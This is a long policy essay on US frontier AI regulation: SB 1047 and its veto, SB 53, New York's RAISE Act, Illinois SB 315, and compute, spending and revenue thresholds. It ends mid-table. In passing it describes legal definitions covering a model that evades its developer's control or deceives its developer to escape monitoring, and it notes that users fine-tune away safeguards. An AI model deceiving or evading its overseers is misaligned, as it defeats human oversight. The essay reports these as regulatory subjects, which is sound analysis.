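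Developers would also file confidential reports on how far AI had automated their own research, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change. ARI wants these reports because automated research could advance models faster than regulators can revise the standards.

Regulators can focus closely on a handful of companies only while frontier models remain expensive to train. Anderljung and colleagues said that if millions of people could train such models, governments might need to put more effort into regulating uses and defending against attacks. Dangerous abilities can also spread when people copy an existing model. In 2023, users posted the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model online within a week of its announcement, although Meta had offered them only to approved researchers.

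ARI itself expects the number of developers and models needing examination to grow. It would let accredited private firms take over some of the work, but only where there were enough of them, and federal examiners would always keep a share. Even with few developers, supervision may be poor, because regulators who depend on the companies for expertise may come to favour them. To reduce this risk, Anderljung and colleagues suggested paying for government experts and restricting moves between regulators and industry.

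The same concentration makes critics suspect that the rules would entrench the largest developers. The usual answer is to exempt smaller developers by setting a threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that training compute rises with cost, so a compute threshold spares smaller companies, but they regard compute as only a first filter for risk. Anthropic would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations only if they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

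A spending threshold protects start-ups from compliance costs better than it protects companies large enough to challenge the leading developers. Suppose that compliance costs $10 million a year. That would add 0.1% to the training bill of a company that spends $10 billion on training, but 10% to that of a company that has just reached ARI's $100 million threshold. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for smaller developers and powers to act against abuses of market dominance. ARI's proposed law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so lawmakers would at least have to reconsider the burden.

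CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest American state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This suggests that the present duties place little burden on the leading companies. It also fits the suspicion that those companies greatly influence which rules pass.

### One fix for everyone

Supporters expect small firms to gain from duties on developers, because a firm building a product could rely on a model its developer had already tested. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for a law that avoids unnecessary barriers for start-ups and others who build on frontier models. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* likewise treats frontier AI separately from AI already in wide use.

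An upstream fix can also make the model less useful to everyone who uses it. In the example of the leaking model, the fix saves a net $28 million. If it also makes the model refuse legitimate requests, and this costs the average company more than $28,000, the fix does more harm than good. Anderljung and colleagues accept that nearly all attempts to stop harmful uses also hinder beneficial ones.

They describe a hypothetical assistant that can help develop new vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would escape vaccine-induced immunity. The developer could keep the vaccine work available by checking who its customers are, restricting fine-tuning and forbidding some applications. They would also count an ability as dangerous only if it significantly increased the risk compared with what people could do without the model. These measures preserve more of the model's value than a blanket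 refusal would, but they leave users less free than the premise implies, since a vaccine researcher would need the developer's approval.

A safeguard that a developer builds into a model lasts only until someone removes it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes a large and growing group of firms that fine-tune or otherwise modify other companies' models. Any of them might weaken a safeguard, even by accident.

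### Acting before the harm

Ramakrishnan observes that the United States has little advance regulation of frontier AI development, so tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, largely governs it. The threat of a lawsuit can make a developer careful, but damages cannot undo deaths, and the threat works less well when the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to prevent it. A developer with $50 billion in assets can lose at most that amount, so its expected liability is only $50 million.

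Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted advance rules only for models that could cause harm too serious for later remedies. They would have reserved licences for the riskiest activities, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified. If licences became necessary, they might have to cover development as well as release, because thieves could steal a model, or its developer could use it internally, before its release. They compared licensing development to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need for test flights in the United States.

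By 2026 the danger was less hypothetical. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. In June the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls the result a de facto licensing scheme. The proposals published that summer differ most over who could stop a release and on what grounds.

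| Proposal | Checks | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Federal evaluation before public release; yearly outside audit | None: the agency recommends and the developer decides | Federal law overrides those on the same frontier risks |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developer's own tests, reviewed by an independent evaluator | An agency could block or deter release, possibly only through a court | Federal law overrides some of them, if it is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |
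| ARI, August 2026 | Government examination of models and safety practices | Emergency order, which lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it | States may set stricter rules |

OpenAI's proposal fits the argument about irreversible harm least well. A developer could publish an alarming evaluation and release the model anyway, and if the agency lacked the staff to meet its deadline, the developer could release the model without any evaluation. Under ARI's emergency power, a court could uphold an order only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, which the government might not have until very late. ARI expects such orders to be rare, because each developer's framework would already have to state when the developer must stop.

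## California's SB 1047, its critics and the laws that followed

SB 1047 would have enacted in California most of what supporters of duties on AI developers propose. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, the Legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that would give legal force to commitments the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), begins with a letter in which current and former employees of frontier AI companies warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction.

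Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

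The developer's main duties concerned "critical harm", which the bill defined narrowly:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- the same level of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if the conduct would be a serious crime for a person;
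- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

This definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The harm from a biased hiring tool or an ordinary phishing campaign would have fallen far short of it.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to state when the developer would shut the model down and how it would test for the risk of critical harm, including the risk after someone removed the model's safeguards or connected it to other software. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full version on request.

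A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and turning off every copy the developer controlled, but not copies on other people's machines. The developer also had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

Besides these specific duties, developers would have had a general duty to take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" a critical harm. Reasonable care is the standard of ordinary negligence law, which requires people to act as a careful person would in the same position. A court would have considered how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of other developers of similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors would have been conclusive.

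Suppose a developer's tests show that a model gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen. The developer adds a filter, which its own testers get around in an hour, but releases the model anyway, as its protocol allows. Under SB 1047, a court could still have found that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it inside the company for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

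The bill also placed duties on cloud providers, because a developer may rent the computers it trains on. These duties applied to anyone operating a cluster of machines capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that theoretical speed, a cluster takes about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the provider had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computers for, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The provider also had to be able to shut down the customer's computing resources promptly.

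SB 1047 would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, who would have enforced the law. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

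The bill would also have voided any contract that shifted liability for a badly designed safeguard onto customers in exchange for access to the model.

### The critics' objections

Ng's complaint that computing power is no better a measure of danger than horsepower applied to the bill's 10^26 threshold. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the threshold only determines which developers the state examines. The developer of a large, harmless model would have had to run tests and keep records, but could then have released it. A state agency would also have updated the compute threshold every year from 2027.

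This reply is weaker than it looks, because the agency could lower the number of operations in the test but could not change the $100 million threshold for training costs, which the statute set and tied to inflation. A company that trained a dangerous biology model for $5 million would have remained outside the law until the Legislature amended it.

Critics also objected that developers would be held responsible for what strangers did. Howard feared this for all but the biggest companies. The words "materially enabling" did make a developer responsible for some of what other people did with its model. But the developer would have been liable for its own lack of care, and only in connection with extreme harms. A developer that had tested its model properly and installed sensible safeguards would have had a good defence if a determined group defeated them.

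Under SB 1047, a developer could not have known in advance how good its safeguards had to be. Neither courts nor standards bodies had worked out what reasonable care means for a frontier model, and the bill would have required developers to consider industry best practices that were still changing. The uncertainty would have been greatest for a developer with few comparable companies to point to. A precise list of safeguards would have reduced it, but one written in 2024 would soon have been out of date.

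Publishing a model's parameters raised a more difficult problem. The bill's shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, not those that others had downloaded. But the duty of reasonable care extended to many modified copies, so before release a developer had to consider that users would fine-tune away the model's trained refusals, which nobody knew how to prevent.

SB 1047 would probably have made it unlawful to openly release a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon, as the bill's supporters intended. Developers could still have openly released models without such abilities after testing them. Critics worried about the cases in between, where a company's cautious lawyers might block a release that a court would have allowed.

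Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, argued that the bill would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) noted that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. The bill would have imposed a developer's duties on the company only if it spent more than $100 million on computing power to train a model from scratch, or more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered one. Below those amounts, it could still have been affected if other companies stopped releasing free models.

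### Newsom's veto

Critics' remaining objection was that the law should regulate harm where it occurs, and Newsom based his veto mainly on this argument. He faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. He also said that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and that its focus on the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security".

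These criticisms imply that the bill covered too few models and that it also covered large models doing harmless work. They are consistent if a law should apply according to the setting in which someone uses AI. Such a law would cover a small model in a dangerous setting but not a large model that summarises meeting notes. Newsom's message therefore favoured regulating uses, and he called for a future bill that focused only on AI in high-risk environments, according to Fortune.

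His description of the burden was partly right. A developer that offered a covered model only for simple tasks would still have needed a protocol, an audit and a way to shut the model down. But a business that built a customer-service chatbot on the same model would have had no duties under the bill unless it did very expensive fine-tuning of its own.

A rule based on high-risk settings also works poorly for the harms the bill addressed, since someone who wants help with a pathogen may work in a garage, which no regulator would list as a high-risk setting. The veto's reasoning is much stronger for hiring, credit and medicine, which the bill did not cover.

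California could also have had both kinds of law. Newsom had signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding weeks, including measures on election deepfakes and watermarks. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argued for doing both, because managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models.

### What survived in three states

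After the veto, Newsom asked Li and other researchers for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), took no position on particular bills but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener then rewrote another bill, SB 53, to focus on transparency and whistleblower protections, and Newsom signed it that September.

New York took a similar path. In June 2025, legislators passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature,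 and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the Act close to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Trigger | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
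| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Same, plus a yearly disclosure statement |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
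| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, from one incident | Same | Same |

All three laws have the kind of trigger that Newsom had criticised. Each uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, regardless of whether the model will be used in a hospital or for something trivial. They drop the $100 million cost condition and use the company's revenue to decide who bears the heavier duties. Newsom's signature on SB 53 suggests that much of the opposition to the trigger in 2024 was actually about the duties attached to it, although by then he also had a year of further advice and experience.

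The later laws dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement, its rules for cloud providers, its ban on unreasonably risky releases and its explicit duty of reasonable care. The legislative findings in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) still say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but none of the Act's operative sections requires them to take it. The Act also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for a harm, which directly addresses the fear that developers would be held responsible for the actions of strangers.

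Each large developer now writes its own framework instead of following a standard set by law. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased parameters from theft. According to Brookings, California also requires a yearly review of the framework and a report on each new model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments. A developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its framework or makes misleading statements about it.

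Under these laws, by contrast, the developer whose testers defeated the pathogen filter in an hour would have complied if its framework permitted the release and it summarised the test results honestly. The state could not penalise it merely for having weak standards. An injured person could still sue under ordinary tort law, which the new statutes leave in place. Publication might also shame the developer into delaying the release, or alert its customers.

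*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to avoid fixed technical requirements, but a weaker one for dropping the duty of reasonable care, which adapts as knowledge improves. The present design also gives developers some reason to promise little, since a vague framework is hard to violate. New York's Act limits this slightly by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and the state's financial regulator, which administers the Act, can add reporting requirements.

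### From critical harm to catastrophic risk

The new definition of catastrophic risk gives a figure for casualties, where SB 1047's definition of critical harm said only "mass casualties", and it doubles the threshold for damage. It also drops SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms. It covers only harm from a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight.

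The phrase about oversight affects which cyberattacks count. If an intruder used a model to write precise instructions for an attack on a power grid, checked each step, and caused $2 billion of damage, that would have been a critical harm under SB 1047. It would probably fall outside the later definition's category for cyberattacks, because a human supervised the model throughout. The same attack would count if an AI agent carried it out by itself. The later definition therefore covers autonomous attacks better than the assisted ones that worried many people in 2024.

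Incident reporting requirements have narrowed too. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's parameters if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as under New York's law, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A thief could therefore copy a frontier model months before the developer had to report anything under the theft provision. The rule on deception is stricter because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

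The penalties are far smaller than SB 1047's. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to have the heavier duties. But the fine is easier to impose, because the attorney general needs to show only that a document is missing or a report is late, while SB 1047's percentage penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat. In New York and Illinois, these fines apply only to large developers, so a company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still report incidents but does not face these fines if it doesn't.

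### Illinois and the return of the audit

Illinois restored the independent audit, a main feature of SB 1047 that California and New York had left out. New York's earlier drafts required an audit, but the final version did not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. From January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version.

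The Illinois audit covers less than SB 1047's would have. Under SB 1047, the auditor would have judged, among other things, whether the developer had met its duty of reasonable care. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has published what it must and followed its own framework, and examines the internal controls behind it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the point is to confirm that companies comply with their own standards. Such an audit can expose a company that promises careful testing and skips it, but does not assess whether the promised testing was adequate.

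Even this limited task needs people who understand frontier models, and independent evaluation was still immature in 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the delay until 2028 gives the field about a year and a half to develop the necessary expertise.

Congress may change the rules before then. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, that would create federal requirements for frontier models. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if that law also requires substantially equivalent independent audits. New York's law does not require audits, and it accepts a federal substitute only for its incident reports. Both provisions depend on Congress leaving state laws in place, and congressional Republicans are pressing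 to override those laws, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

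## Regulating the company instead of the model

California, New York and Illinois look first at the training compute of a company's models, then at the company's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the company. Their sample wording for a frontier AI statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They would let legislators choose a different sum. Only work on broadly capable models counts towards the total, so a bank could spend $2 billion on fraud-detection software and stay outside the law. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

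They take no position on how much the law should demand. It could require the companies only to disclose their riskiest activities, or it could require licences, constant inspections and staff clearances, as in nuclear power. In between, it could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors before an especially risky decision.

One practical advantage of regulating the company is that the law doesn't have to define a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, and a law that requires a report on each new one leaves them to decide which updates count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or running. Between those reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in ability or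 a substantial added risk of severe harm. Lawyers could still argue about what counts as "major", but the argument would be about danger rather than whether a model is new.

### Risks that no single model contains

Ball and Ramakrishnan give three examples of risks that rules about a model's properties would miss. In one, a developer discovers a powerful training method and guards it badly, and a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. The adversary steals the method rather than a model, and none of the developer's models misbehaves. Legislators could try to regulate dangerous algorithms directly, but they would struggle to describe them in advance, and a good description might reveal the method. A developer creates a similar problem if it fails to vet its staff and so lets a saboteur into its safety systems.

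This example counts against duties that cover only models. It is a much weaker argument against a compute trigger, because a law can use one model's training compute to decide whether to regulate the whole company, including its secrets and staff.

Their second example does bear on the trigger. A developer can split a complex task into parts and run dozens or hundreds of small models on them in parallel. The whole system may be as dangerous as one large model, even though each small model may fall far below a compute threshold and running a thousand copies of it adds nothing to its training compute. A spending trigger would cover a large developer that builds such a system, but not a downstream firm with a budget of $20 million that assembles the same system from open-weight models.

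The third is internal deployment. A company might use its own model to make money on the financial markets, where the danger depends partly on the trading strategy, the staff and other software. Two of its models can also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable autonomous agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a much weaker model trained on some unpublished data on biological threats. An examiner who tested each model separately might pass both.

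California is considering a duty of this kind. In November 2026 a state report recommended giving California the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, an AI model designs its successor without human input. A cap would regulate how a company does this research, whatever the size of the model doing it.

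### What a compute threshold counts

A common approximation of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, takes about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the American states' threshold of 10^26.

The formula describes pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. When the EU drafted the AI Act, this stage took 90–99% of training compute, according to a 2025 essay that Epoch AI, a research group, wrote with policy staff from Google DeepMind. At that time, more compute reliably produced a more capable model. Several newer methods have weakened that relationship.

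**Reinforcement learning.** After pre-training, developers reward a model for good answers, which can teach it to reason through hard problems. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o in 2024. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems, although part of the gain came from giving o1 more time to reason about each question. The reasoning training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training. Adding a tenth to the 2.4 × 10^25 operations in the example above gives 2.64 × 10^25, an increase that would be unlikely to move a model past a threshold set in powers of ten. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, but it gives every operation the same weight.

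Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU counts this compute toward a model's training total, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, did not.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating a large "teacher". An early student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, uses 5 × 10^24 to generate its outputs, and trains the student on them with 2 × 10^25. If the law counts only the student's training, the total is 2 × 10^25. Adding the operations used to generate the outputs raises it to 2.5 × 10^25, and adding the teacher's own training raises it to 3.25 × 10^26. Only the last total crosses the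 American threshold. Counting the teacher's training would identify more capable students, but it could also cover a start-up that had imitated someone else's teacher.

Training often crashes, and the developer restarts it from an earlier saved version. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice toward the model's training compute, and whether compute spent on an experimental technique should count if the technique added nothing. A rule that counts everything would make a model look more dangerous than an identical one whose developer made fewer mistakes.

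Other cases are harder. If a model keeps learning after release, all the compute that runs it might count as training. If a covered model discovers a better architecture (basic design), a successor using it might need too little compute to be covered. Legislators can settle these cases, but each state may settle them differently, so the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in its neighbour. Developers would also have a reason to account for compute in ways that keep a model just below the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit those accounts.

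Still, compute has practical advantages that other measures lack. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it can be compared across companies. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would track the risk more directly, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. Kaplan (2026) points out that pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would not capture the kind of improvement that separated o1 from GPT-4o.

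### Forecasts and the Claude figures

Critics of fixed thresholds used to worry mainly that the thresholds would soon cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (90% ranges). The number of new models crossing each threshold would grow every year. A threshold that stayed at one-tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year.

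In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

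Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same disclosure that day. He said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own can miss capable models, and that it had already kept the rules from covering an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

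These are one company's figures, and other developers mostly keep theirs secret. But one frontier developer is enough to show that a model can lead the field even if it was trained with less compute than the threshold. Setting the threshold as a fraction of the largest training run would not necessarily help. If the largest run used 10^27 operations, a threshold one-tenth as high would again be 10^26, and the same Claude models would still fall below it.

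According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the technology investor David Sacks objected in October 2026 to a draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, because its lower threshold of 10^25 would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The financial test in Anthropic's June framework would guard against this by exempting start-ups until they grew large.

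### What SB 53 would still require

Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described SB 53 in July 2025 as a measure for the largest AI companies, but the enacted law still determines which companies it covers by the models they train. It defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, including those the developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training such a model, and a large frontier developer if its revenue also exceeds the law's threshold.

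In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that McCandlish had confirmed that Anthropic's figures include the training that follows pre-training. The Claude models in question therefore seem to fall below California's line by the state's count as well as Anthropic's own. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. If either did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and the question is what obligations it has for its smaller models.

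| Duty in SB 53 | Whom or what it attaches to | Effect for a Claude model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Report published on release | Each new or substantially modified frontier model | Lapses |
| Safety framework | Large frontier developer, for its frontier models | Anthropic must still have one, but need not apply it to this model |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developer, for its frontier models | Continue, but may leave this model out |
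| Incident reports | Frontier developer, for its frontier models | None needed if the incident involves only this model |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Frontier developer's activities | Remains |

The duties in SB 53 that seem to cover the whole company mostly apply only to its frontier models. Anthropic would still have to publish a framework, but that framework could lawfully leave out the model that most of its customers use. The company may choose to test that model and publish the results, but SB 53 does not require it to.

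A competitor that had never begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations would have no obligations under SB 53, even if it earned $20 billion a year, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test. A trigger of $1 billion in research spending would probably cover that competitor, and a duty to assess everything it trains or runs would extend to its smaller models.

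California has a chance to change this because SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to these definitions every year from January 2027. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape the law for years.

### Split companies, small companies and foreign ones

A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting itself up. A developer with a $1.8 billion research budget, for example, could set up two subsidiaries with $900 million each and claim that neither is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law already deals with this tactic. Banking regulators check whether companies are under common control, labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer, and courts can sometimes disregard the legal separation between a subsidiary and its owner.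 A sudden split would also be easy to notice because there are so few frontier companies. SB 53 blocks the simplest version of the tactic by adding together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates.

Discounts may be harder to police than splits. A cloud company that invests in a developer might supply it with computing power below the market price, so that $1.2 billion of research appears in the accounts as $700 million. A statute could value computing power at market rates, as SB 1047 did for its $100 million test, but regulators would then have to count chips and hours again.

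Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the second objection, that dangerous abilities could spread until firms far below the spending threshold can produce them. They reply that the largest developers would still need special attention, since new kinds of risk would appear at those firms first. They admit they have no very good answer for other developers. If the dangerous models came from a manageable number of smaller firms, a second entity-based law might cover those firms. If almost anyone could build one, the state might have to restrict who could possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in stronger defences for critical infrastructure.

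There is a similar gap with foreign companies. A statute can define a covered developer regardless of nationality, but an American regulator cannot easily inspect the accounts or verify the compute of a laboratory in another country.

The Claude figures make this objection more pressing, because a method that lets Anthropic reach the frontier with less compute could let others do the same. backslashN worried that people might soon be able to train a dangerous model with too little compute for anyone to monitor. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and that the most capable models may still need more than 10^26 operations.

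The cost of the research offers some reassurance. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations would then cost about $140 million. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that money went to answering customers' requests, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the research behind a final run can cost far more than the run itself. An imitator that obtained the results of that research could avoid most of the cost, so the theft of algorithmic secrets is a problem for both spending and compute triggers.

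### Spending, revenue or compute

In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (2025), Guido Appenzeller and Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz argue that small companies can build expensive models, so thresholds based on compute or training cost will burden them as well as large companies. A company with high revenue has found customers and can afford lawyers and auditors. Revenue is also easier to attribute than training costs when several firms contribute to a model. If one developer spends $10 million fine-tuning a model on which another spent $40 million, it is unclear whether the first developer's model cost $10 million or $50 million.

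One of Appenzeller and Perault's examples is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on the written reasoning of another model. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000. The research behind it very likely cost millions, and all the related research by both companies perhaps $1 billion. They think as much as 90% of a model's true cost can come before the final run.

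That is a good argument against counting only the final run. It also gives some support to a trigger based on total research spending, which would include the other 90%. Appenzeller and Perault would object that start-ups need to spend heavily on research to compete. This is a real concern with a threshold of $100 million, but much less so with one of $1 billion a year.

A company's revenue indicates whether it can afford to comply, but not whether its models are dangerous. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train the world's most capable model for its own research and sell nothing. The level of the revenue threshold also matters. Appenzeller and Perault contrast a Colorado proposal that would have exempted only developers with revenue below $5 million, and so would have covered many start-ups, with a Texas proposal that set the threshold at $100 billion, which would exempt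 even a leading developer until its sales had grown enormously.

A fixed spending threshold becomes outdated as companies' budgets grow. In 2023, when Anthropic was already a leading developer, it spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure, which is below the $1 billion threshold. By late 2026, its annual rate of spending was close to forty times the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a spending trigger to need fewer revisions than a compute trigger, since the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. That is plausible for the list of companies, but less so for the dollar amount if smaller competitors increase their budgets nearly as fast as the leading ones.

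A hybrid trigger can cover companies that meet all of several tests, which narrows the law, or any one of them, which widens it. The table applies five triggers to four invented companies. The first trains excellent models with 8 × 10^25 operations, spends $10 billion a year on research and earns $5 billion from AI. The second is the laboratory with no sales, which has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and spends $3 billion a year. The third is a start-up that spends $40 million, earns $5 million and uses 10^24 operations to distil a model with dangerous biological abilities. The fourth is a retailer that earns $50 billion from groceries and fine-tunes a small model for its website.

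| Company | Model above 10^26 | Research above $1 billion | Revenue above $500 million | SB 53's heavier duties | Anthropic's June proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient developer | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
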